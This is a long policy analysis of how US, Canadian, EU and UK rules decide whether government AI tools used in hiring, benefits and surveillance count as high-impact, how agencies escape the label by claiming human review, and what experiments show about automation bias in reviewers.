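Kupor's starting point is that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work. Human oversight by itself does not exempt a use, but Kupor reasons that such a review gives the decision its own justification.

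By the same reasoning, an agency must treat a use as high-impact if officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without independently reviewing the underlying record, even if the process nominally includes a review step. An appendix applies the test to seven common uses. Several involve a crediting plan, the agency's scoring guide for applicants.

| Use of AI in hiring | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
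|---|---|---|
| Drafting position descriptions and job announcements | an official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | the official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Drafting job analyses, qualification requirements, crediting plans and interview questions | staff validate the draft against the job's actual duties before use | staff do not perform and document that validation |
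| Screening résumés and eligibility documents | the official evaluates the whole package and justifies the result from it | officials ratify the output without reviewing the record |
| Proposing rejections, or explaining how well candidates match | the official traces the reasons to evidence in the application | the official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Rating, ranking or scoring candidates | the official evaluates the whole package and can trace each score to the plan and the applicant's answers | nobody can trace the score, or AI is the only scorer and leaves no reviewable basis |
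| Checking the file before a final offer | the AI points out missing paperwork for staff to follow up | the output influences ranking, rating or eligibility |
| Analysing completed hiring in aggregate | no individual decision depends on the analysis | staff reuse it for a decision about an identifiable person and that use meets the definition |

The three uses in the middle of the table, from screening to scoring, are presumed high-impact. For the check before a final offer, Kupor adds that the absence of a flag cannot replace an official's required certification.

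The conditions for scoring are the hardest to apply. Kupor repeats the requirement to evaluate the whole package, then adds that an official should be able to review how each score was derived, "including in summary form". A busy agency could have its staff confirm scores from a short derivation instead of evaluating the whole package. A language model can also write a plausible reason for every element of a crediting plan even if those reasons did not produce the score.

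### When review removes the duty to review

Kupor's reading has good support in the text of M-25-21. If every AI summary an official saw were a principal basis, the word "principal" would add nothing and no case would fit the category in OMB's footnote. The reading also suits the purpose of the safeguards. An official who has read an application and can point to the line that disqualifies the applicant has already done most of what human review is meant to do. Because the exception depends on that work, agencies have a reason to make sure someone does it.

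Critics can object that the argument is circular, because human oversight is one of the safeguards that the high-impact label triggers, and here the agency avoids the label by claiming human review. It also avoids the testing and independent assessment that might have shown the review was only nominal. UK law has a similar structure. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a London local government innovation body, notes that human review determines whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also a compliance task in its own right.

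Kupor anticipates the objection and answers it by requiring evidence. A claim of human review "does not, by itself, remove a use from the definition", and the documented record must show that the official's independent judgment supplied the justification. When AI explains how well a candidate matches a job, the file must contain the official's own conclusion, and the rationale must cite specific application material. For screening, the agency should also check accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to results that would remove an applicant. In the template wording for a determination, the agency commits to revisit the determination if testing or audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented".

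In practice the evidence may be hard to produce. For screening, the official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Nobody can directly observe whether an official could do this, and one who has already read the AI's summary cannot read the documents as if they had not seen it. Reading the documents also takes time, and AI can shorten only the searching and drafting. If a vacancy attracts 400 applicants and each package takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all takes 100 hours with or without AI. If screening suddenly takes 20 hours, the most likely explanation is that officials have stopped reading most of the packages.

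OMB's phrase "a principal basis" also weakens Kupor's reading. Kupor treats the justification as coming from the official's review rather than from the AI, but the indefinite article allows for both. Suppose an AI tool ranks 400 applicants, and an official reads the top 20 applications and chooses one for excellent reasons. Those reasons justify the choice among the 20, but the other 380 applicants lost because of the ranking, even if the official reviewed the winner's record independently. Kupor's conditions would catch this case if the agency applied them to each rejected applicant, which would take the most work.

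An outsider could check part of this. OMB requires each agency to publish a summary of every determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, so a reader should be able to find the agency's claim that its officials review the record. The evidence for that claim is in the hiring files, which contain applicants' personal information. Auditors with access could examine them, since Kupor requires each hiring action to stay "documented and auditable". The memo gives rejected applicants no right to learn how often the official disagreed with the software. Agencies could publish those rates and their sampling results, but Kupor does not require it.

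### Material influence

Australia's rule covers more of the decisions that people make with a program's help. From 10 December 2026, its privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies certain programs that make or inform significant decisions about individuals. The program must be "substantially and directly related" to the decision. According to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), the Australian regulator's guidance counts a program as substantially related if it is a key factor in a person's decision. A decision could still meet this test if the person also had independent reasons for it, because a program can be one key factor among several. But the new obligation is only to disclose, so the broad wording places fairly little burden on organisations.

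The EU's AI Act reverses the usual order by treating any use on its list as high-risk from the start. Article 6(3) exempts a system only if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. Recital 53 illustrates the pattern check with software that compares a teacher's marks with the teacher's usual grading. A listed system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

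The European Commission's service desk for the Act gives examples from public benefits. A tool that flags applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler then assesses each one, because the flag exposes the applicant to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A chatbot that answers a handler's legal questions about a particular claim is also high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports falls under the exception if the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A tool that translates applications also falls under the exception, because the service desk does not consider translation decisive for eligibility. The US list presumes that translation is covered when it directly informs an agency's decision, so the European test is not wider in every respect.

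The medical summary and Kupor's résumé summary fall outside their respective definitions largely because a person is supposed to read the underlying record. Kupor's functional test is stricter in one way, since a use comes back within the definition if officials stop reading. The Commission's examples describe what a system is "intended" to do, so it is unclear how far the classification would change if handlers stopped reading the reports. The Commission's general guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft when the law firm Matheson summarised them in *Is your AI System high risk* (2026).

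### One hundred flags

An invented case shows how much depends on the wording. A national benefits agency trains a model on claimants' records and past fraud cases. In one month the model flags 100 claims, and an official looks at each one, stops 97 payments and clears three. The official might leave a reasoned file, in which each note records what a bank statement or employer's letter showed and which rule the claimant broke, or a bare file, in which every note reads "high score, consistent with fraud". The table assumes that the stakes are high enough and that no exemption applies.

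| Reliance test | Reasoned file | Bare file |
|---|---|---|
| "Entirely automated" (UK intelligence services) | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Solely" (GDPR) | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| "No meaningful human involvement" (UK) | Not covered | Probably covered |
| "A principal basis" (US, on Kupor's reading) | Usually not high-impact | High-impact |
| "Substantially and directly related" (Australia) | Probably covered | Covered |
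| "Materially influencing" (EU AI Act) | High-risk | High-risk |

The intelligence services' wording shows how little human involvement a narrow test requires. If it were applied to benefit claims, an official's opportunity to reject any flag would be enough, even if the official never opened a claim.

Under the GDPR, the bare file looks like the token review that regulators have long rejected. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the flag itself might also count as an automated decision, because a flag that leads to a stopped payment 97 times in 100 resembles a score that leads to refusal "in almost all cases". But the 97% rate is the same for the reasoned file, and there the agency could answer that its official relied on the bank statements rather than the flag. The banks in SCHUFA apparently could not have said this about their refusals. A court would then have to consider what the official did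 as well as how often flags led to stopped payments. If the flags did count as automated decisions, the agency could still use them under a law that authorised the practice and provided safeguards.

The UK test applies to each decision separately. If an official wrote proper reasons for 60 claims and ran out of time for the other 40, the decisions on those 40 would probably count as solely automated, even though the same person signed all 100.

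In the United States, AI used for fraud detection in government services is presumed high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision. Kupor's memo covers only hiring, so a benefits agency would have to borrow its reasoning and document why the reasoned file rebuts the presumption. The memo's treatment of checks before a job offer gives some support, since it lets the AI raise an issue as long as any action against the candidate rests on verified source documents. On that view, the flag only starts an inquiry. The Commission treats the same flag as part of what happens to the claimant, which is why the AI Act covers both files. The fraud model also profiles people, so the Act's exception would be unavailable however well the official worked.

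The agreement rate cannot show which kind of review took place. If 97 of the 100 flagged claims were fraudulent, a careful official and a careless one could both agree 97 times. If only 60 were, a careful official would have cleared about 40, and stopping 97 payments would mean that at least 37 people wrongly lost theirs. The three cleared claims show that the official had the power to disagree, but they are very weak evidence of how the rest were reviewed. Even good notes are imperfect evidence, since software could have drafted them all.

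An auditor could learn more by removing the scores and notes from 20 of the 97 files and giving them to a second official. If the second official would stop 19 of the payments, the original decisions were probably sound, whether or not the first official reached them independently. If the second official would stop only 12, the agency has good evidence that the first official was ratifying the model's output. An agency that had adopted Kupor's model wording would then have to revisit its finding that the use was not high-impact.

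## Who applies the definition, and how a use is exempted

In the United States, the agency that uses an AI tool normally decides whether it is high-impact. No outside body has to agree before the tool goes into use, though OMB can ask to see the agency's reasoning. Canada and the European Union also leave the first classification to the organisation concerned, but have different rules on what it must write down and who can read it.

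### Three routes around the safeguards

To rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact, an agency must make a written determination. "An appropriate agency official" makes it and notifies the chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency has to appoint. OMB does not require the officer's consent, but the officer can overrule the determination at any time and apply the safeguards.

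An agency can also keep the high-impact label and avoid some or all of the safeguards, through a waiver or a pilot programme.

| Route | Who acts | Condition | What it lifts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer | The use does not meet the definition | All seven safeguards | None |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A safeguard would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | Only the safeguards it names | The officer must recertify it every year |
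| Pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies the trial | Limited scale and duration; people can opt in or out where possible | Any safeguard that is not practicable during the trial | "Limited", with no figure |

Waiving one safeguard therefore takes more procedure than avoiding all seven by finding that a use falls outside the definition. For a waiver, the chief AI officer needs a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and must report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Kupor's model waiver for hiring tools also lists the controls that remain in place and how long the waiver will last. The procedures differ because an agency that asks for a waiver has accepted that the use is serious. Still, an agency with a borderline tool has an incentive to argue that the definition does not cover it.

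Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, with the label for each. For deployed uses labeled high-impact, and only those, the agency must answer further questions, such as whether it tested the tool, assessed its impact and set up an appeal process. OMB's list of inventory fields has a multiple-choice question about the label but no field for the reason, although M-25-21 separately requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification.

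### The April 2026 deadline

Under the Biden administration's memo, agencies had until December 2024 to put similar safeguards in place. OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* lists independent evaluations, impact assessments and the mitigation of emerging risks as the practices for which agencies most often needed more time. M-25-21 has no such extension. From 3 April 2026, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that lacked a required safeguard, unless it could waive the safeguard or justify a different label for the use.

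For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards, and NASA said it had removed such uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired another four or moved them back to development.

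Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some uses. In April, the Energy Department removed it from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have been right, because an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, but the agencies made them just as the label began to carry duties.

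Several agencies at least partly missed the deadline. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still under development and the independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement. The State Department's inventory listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Each agency is left to enforce the order to stop its own non-compliant uses.

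Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop describes one, for an AI tool that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory use to find lessons learned in past documents. The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the tool's independent review, but the department labels the tool not high-impact, and tools with that label don't need a waiver.

### What the inventories count

The latest federal inventory covers 2025, and OMB published the consolidated version in April 2026.

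| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses with the stricter label | 351 ("rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting") | 445 ("high-impact") |
| Share of all uses | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Presumed high-impact, determined not to be | No separate category | 110 |
| Relief from safeguards | 206 year-long extensions | Very few waivers; no published total found |

The labelled uses come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), and the 110 determinations come from FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Published rates of growth in AI uses from 2024 to 2025 conflict because the 2024 total changed. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105% growth from a base of 1,757 uses. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives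 a final 2024 total of 2,133, which lowers the growth to 69%. The 1,757 figure is probably an early count, as several departments were missing from the first consolidated list.

The labelled share fell partly because of a change in NASA's reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, still lower than in 2024 but by a smaller margin.

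Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Agencies kept the stricter label on 175 uses that had it in 2024, removed it from 32 and added it to eight others. The labels were therefore fairly stable across two administrations with different views on regulation. Agencies explained more than half of the removals by saying that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, and the removals included machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices.

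Agencies determined that roughly one listed use did not qualify for every four uses they labelled high-impact. The share of uses that are high-impact varies widely between agencies. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that it is 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. At Health and Human Services (HHS), two of nearly 450 uses are high-impact. Differences in the agencies' work explain some of the gap, but HHS deals with health, which is one of the interests the definition protects.

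Some HHS entries are hard to assess from outside. In 2024 the department described a tool that would recommend which reports about the safety of released migrant children its staff should read first. A very similar entry for 2025 describes a tool that extracts data from the reports and checks whether they are complete, but does not mention ranking them. HHS determined that this tool was not high-impact. That label is reasonable if the department removed the ranking but not if it only rewrote the description, and the inventory does not show which happened. HHS also plans to have generative AI make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays from nurses and other health workers, and it did not list that use even as presumed high-impact.

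The inventory also excludes national security systems, intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which reported 378 uses internally as of February 2026, according to GAO. Civilian agencies can withhold uses that the law protects from disclosure, though not to avoid embarrassment. In June 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses, and GAO found 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. FedScoop reported that the FBI's senior AI official said the bureau has 139 approved uses, more than double its public entries. An agency that withholds a use with a waiver must still publish how many safeguards it waived. OMB's reporting instructions require no such count for withheld uses that an agency determined not to be high-impact.

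### Homeland Security's entries

The Department of Homeland Security has more than 200 AI uses, of which more than 50 are high-impact. It missed the April deadline and posted a revised inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the July inventory with January's.

| Tool | Change in July | Reason given | Safeguard answers |
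|---|---|---|---|
| Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to check visa applicants | High-impact to "determined not" | It works as an advanced search function | Not reported |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, at the border agency | High-impact to "determined not" | None | Deleted |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None | Given, with appeals marked "not applicable" |
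| License Plate Capture and Analysis, at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Moved back to a pilot | None | Deleted; all had been "in-progress" |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services, at ICE | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | None needed | Given, including risks and mitigation |

The Consular Consolidated Database uses facial recognition to detect visa fraud. DHS also has Mobile Fortify, which matches faces with government records so that agents can identify people during enforcement operations. It labels Mobile Fortify high-impact, but its stated reason for exempting the database could exempt Mobile Fortify too, since both search a database. A plausible argument for treating them differently, which DHS's stated reason does not include, is that an officer with a visa application has time and a file to read, while an agent in the street may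 act on a match at once. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites reporting that ICE has called the app's matches a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

ICE avoided the full safeguards for the licence plate tool without disputing its label. The tool had been operational since September 2025, and OMB's list of presumed uses includes tracking private vehicles over time in public places. ICE called it a pilot, and pilots are exempt from the full safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The public entry gives no such limits. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when DHS decides a system is less risky than it had thought, "the file gets thinner". He also credited the department for the translation entry, which names the vendor and the risks. But that entry also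 showed that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

The department also retired an ICE résumé-screening tool that it had labelled high-impact. Another agency could label a similar tool differently under Kupor's later guidance.

DHS has since widened its own power to make exceptions. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that a directive in force since September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use them to bypass M-25-21, and the power matters most for limits that exist only in DHS's own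 rules.

### What auditors found

Auditors have found gaps in both the inventories and the safeguards. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five deployed high-impact tools that help the IRS select its workload. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments that predated M-25-21. Four had no records of data quality testing. All five draw on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it in place of source systems for operational decisions. As of July 2026, the IRS had still not received implementation guidance from the Treasury. In September, more than five months after the deadline, the IRS promised to finish the assessments by November, although M-25-21 directs agencies to stop a high-impact use until it complies.

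The Small Business Administration had used machine learning to look for loan fraud since at least 2021 but did not publish its first inventory of AI uses until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. An internal list from 2024 contained 21 uses. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 the agency had paused or decommissioned these uses, or had never deployed them.

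GAO's findings on DHS show the limits of checking whether an agency has completed its AI inventory. In 2024 GAO found that DHS did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not. In February 2026 GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. These judgments are largely compatible, because a complete entry can still contain little information about how well the tool works. GAO's review also came before DHS deleted safeguard answers in July.

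### Whether agencies should classify themselves

The agencies' best argument is that the reliance test depends on facts they know better than anyone else, such as which documents staff open and how much time they have. An outside office would have to learn these facts for each tool, which would sit idle in the meantime. Supporters can add that agencies also err towards caution, as Kupor's office found in hiring. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) sets policy along similar lines, describing chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who should not be "overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

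Critics also point out that the officer who can overrule a doubtful determination has the job of promoting AI in the same agency. OMB also encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a programme's results assess and accept its AI risks. These officials know the workflow, but they also have to do the extra work if the label applies. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS avoids the stricter label by pointing to the person who reviews the output, and calls this defence a fallacy. M-25-21 partly supports Froude, because human oversight alone does not settle whether the label applies. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part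 of the decision-making process. Friedler's test would leave agencies less room for judgment, but it would also cover many tools that do little harm.

The objection about delay is weaker if outsiders review only the determinations. The 2025 inventory had 110 of them, and at five working days each, reviewing them all would occupy two or three people for a year. The agency could keep the safeguards in place until the reviewer agreed, so the only uses delayed would be those it wanted to remove from the high-impact category. Such a review would still miss any use that the agency never recognised as being on the list, as may have happened with the HHS scholarship tool.

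Canadian departments also score their own systems, but they must publish the assessment whatever the resulting level, so even the passport tool has a public one. In the United States, once an agency finds that a use is not high-impact, outsiders lose most of the detail that would help them check that finding.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, decides whether the system is high-risk. The provider may know little about how officials in a particular agency use the output. A provider that believes a listed system is not high-risk must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and show it to national authorities on request. The Act as adopted also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public if the system is for law enforcement, migration or border control. In November 2025,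 the European Commission proposed dropping this registration duty. Authorities can reassess the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

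## The human review that follows, and whether it works

Once an agency accepts that a definition covers its software, the rules rarely require a person to decide every case. Most require some form of human supervision, which the agency chooses, and let the affected person ask for the decision to be reconsidered afterwards. Canada's higher impact levels and one European rule on biometric identification require human approval before anyone acts on the software's output.

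### What each label requires

Three of the seven practices that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI concern human review. On oversight, OMB tells agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". That could mean an official who approves every output or a supervisor who looks at weekly totals. Agencies must also build in a fail-safe against significant harm, but only where this is practicable and fits their existing practices. According to a footnote, the standard is flexible because an automatic safety mechanism may have to act at once, and requiring approval first would defeat its purpose. This reason is sound for emergencies, but it does not explain why the same loose standard applies to a decision to stop a benefit, which could wait a day.

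Operators must receive periodic training on the system they use so they can interpret and act on its output. An agency may extend an existing process to handle appeals, and should avoid burdening the people who appeal. None of the seven practices requires the agency to tell people that AI was involved, so a claimant may appeal without knowing there was a score to dispute.

Canada's requirements increase with a system's impact level. At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires human intervention at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. A Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head before it can operate, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. From Level II upwards, departments must post a plain-language notice that software will make the decision in whole or in part.

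The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed more detailed rules for human review. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At the higher levels, they would review its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also have to record every human override and use the records to find faults. These records would be the simplest evidence of whether reviewers ever disagree with the software. The government's June 2025 amendments strengthened testing and monitoring.

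The EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

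Remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance against a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments have most reason to identify people from a distance in these fields, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

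These European oversight duties do not yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III. The postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025 became law on 27 July 2026 and moved their start to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in use before that date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use.

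The GDPR gives the affected person a right, rather than the organisation a general duty to supervise. Article 22 guarantees human intervention only for solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent. Many government decisions are based on a law instead, which must lay down suitable safeguards. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, treats human intervention as a minimum safeguard for these decisions too. Its requirements for the reviewer are similar to those in the ICO's draft guidance.

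| Rule | Human approval before the decision takes effect | Preparation of reviewers | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, high-impact AI | Not required; oversight must be "suitable" | Periodic training on the specific system | Human review and appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Canada, Levels I and II (2023 text) | Not required | None at Level I; documentation at Level II | Any recourse that already applies |
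| Canada, Levels III and IV (2023 text) | Required | Courses, which recur at Level IV with proof of completion | Any recourse that already applies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI | Only for remote biometric identification, by two people, with exceptions | Competence, training, authority and support | No appeal under Article 14 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not required if an exception permits the decision | Authority and capability to change the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest |

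These duties all rely on a human reviewer noticing enough of the software's mistakes, but none specifies how many is enough.

### What experiments on reviewers have found

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software raised no alert (an error of omission). Most experiments measure errors of commission, because it is easy to give someone a wrong recommendation and count how often they accept it.

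The most direct evidence from a military setting comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

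When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to check it, the cadets changed an estimated 8.3% of their answers to the wrong one (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in it and performance in practice rounds.

This is encouraging for armed forces, but the comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become common. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who can hardly do a task has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. The cadets were students and had only a few seconds per picture. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

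The percentages also count only changed answers, so a participant who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice does not count as biased. Officials usually see the flag before reading the file and never commit to an answer beforehand, so the flag probably influences them more than the advice influenced participants in this experiment.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to use because only about half of the trials had correct advice, which would mean participants rejected nearly all of it. The count almost certainly includes people whose first answer already matched the advice. Aversion does happen, though, and can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a combat system's correct identification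 of it as civilian.

The public sample came from an earlier and larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), published in a journal in 2024. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports results from 9,000 adults who did the same aircraft task. The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The advice was wrong as often as it was right, so these figures measure reliance on the AI rather than error. The pattern raises the concern that a short training course may make people more trusting of AI without giving them enough knowledge to be careful, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. In the later comparison with cadets, knowledge of AI did not predict errors once the researchers had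 controlled for other differences.

The best-known experiments with civil servants found less automation bias than these. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands in which participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert that conflicted with other evidence. In the first study, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second study, however, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

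The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert. If they are right, the result might not hold without a recent scandal. Agreement rates can also hide selective adherence, because a reviewer who corrects half the errors about one group and none about another may still have a respectable average.

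Reviewers can also make predictions less accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which members of the public, not judges, made predictions from pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did alone, and they could not judge how accurate their own predictions were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes work by Stevenson (2018) on Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An agency that evaluates its reviewers only in the first months after a launch may therefore get misleading results.

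Newer studies test tools closer to those that offices now use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. In many office systems, an official can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

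*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In one, showing participants arguments for both possible answers helped only when the AI was wrong. In the other, participants searched the web before deciding and became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was incorrect. Checking an AI's answer therefore does not guarantee an independent judgment, since people may look for evidence that supports the answer they have already seen.

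Better software does not by itself solve automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. After confirming 500 correct flags in a row, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

There is less evidence from actual workplaces. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the British data protection regulator, the ICO, examined more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment for its new guidance, the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Both findings concern whether review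 happened, and neither includes figures for how many errors reviewers caught.

### Whether oversight policies make things worse

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher and one of the two researchers behind the pretrial experiment, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also legitimise faulty or controversial software, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. Vendors and agencies then escape responsibility, and the blame for a bad decision is likely to fall on a front-line official who had little chance of preventing it.

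Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification. Green calls this institutional oversight, as opposed to relying on individual officials.

Green's second claim depends partly on what would happen without the policies. A weak reviewer is better than none if the agency would have bought the software anyway and the reviewer corrects more harm than he or she adds. But the policy can leave people worse off if the promise of human review is what persuades legislators or courts to accept the software. Kupor's reading of "principal basis" is a clear legal example of Green's argument, because an official's review can take a hiring tool outside the high-impact label. If that review were nominal,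 it would have removed safeguards instead of adding one. The documents that Kupor requires give some protection, but they do not measure how many errors the official catches.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the evidence does not show that reviewers are useless. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, and a reviewer who catches three errors in ten still protects three people from a wrong decision. Institutional checks can also supplement individual review rather than replace it. M-25-21 already requires testing before deployment and an assessment by someone outside the development team, while Canada requires departments to publish their impact assessments and, from Level II, a review by outside experts. Canada's arrangement is closer to what Green wants, though the public can read the assessment but cannot reject the system.

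Both sets of rules focus mainly on the software. M-25-21 calls for "assessment" of operators, which an agency could interpret to include measuring how often they catch mistakes, but it does not explicitly require this. That measurement would be the easiest part of Green's proposal to add, and it would not need a public vote.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to human reasons, and someone must be able to trace its behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. A claimant may reasonably want such a person to answer for the decision even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. But an official who signs 200 recommendations a day probably satisfies neither condition, so this reply supports careful review but not the routine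 signature that Green attacks.

### What is left after review

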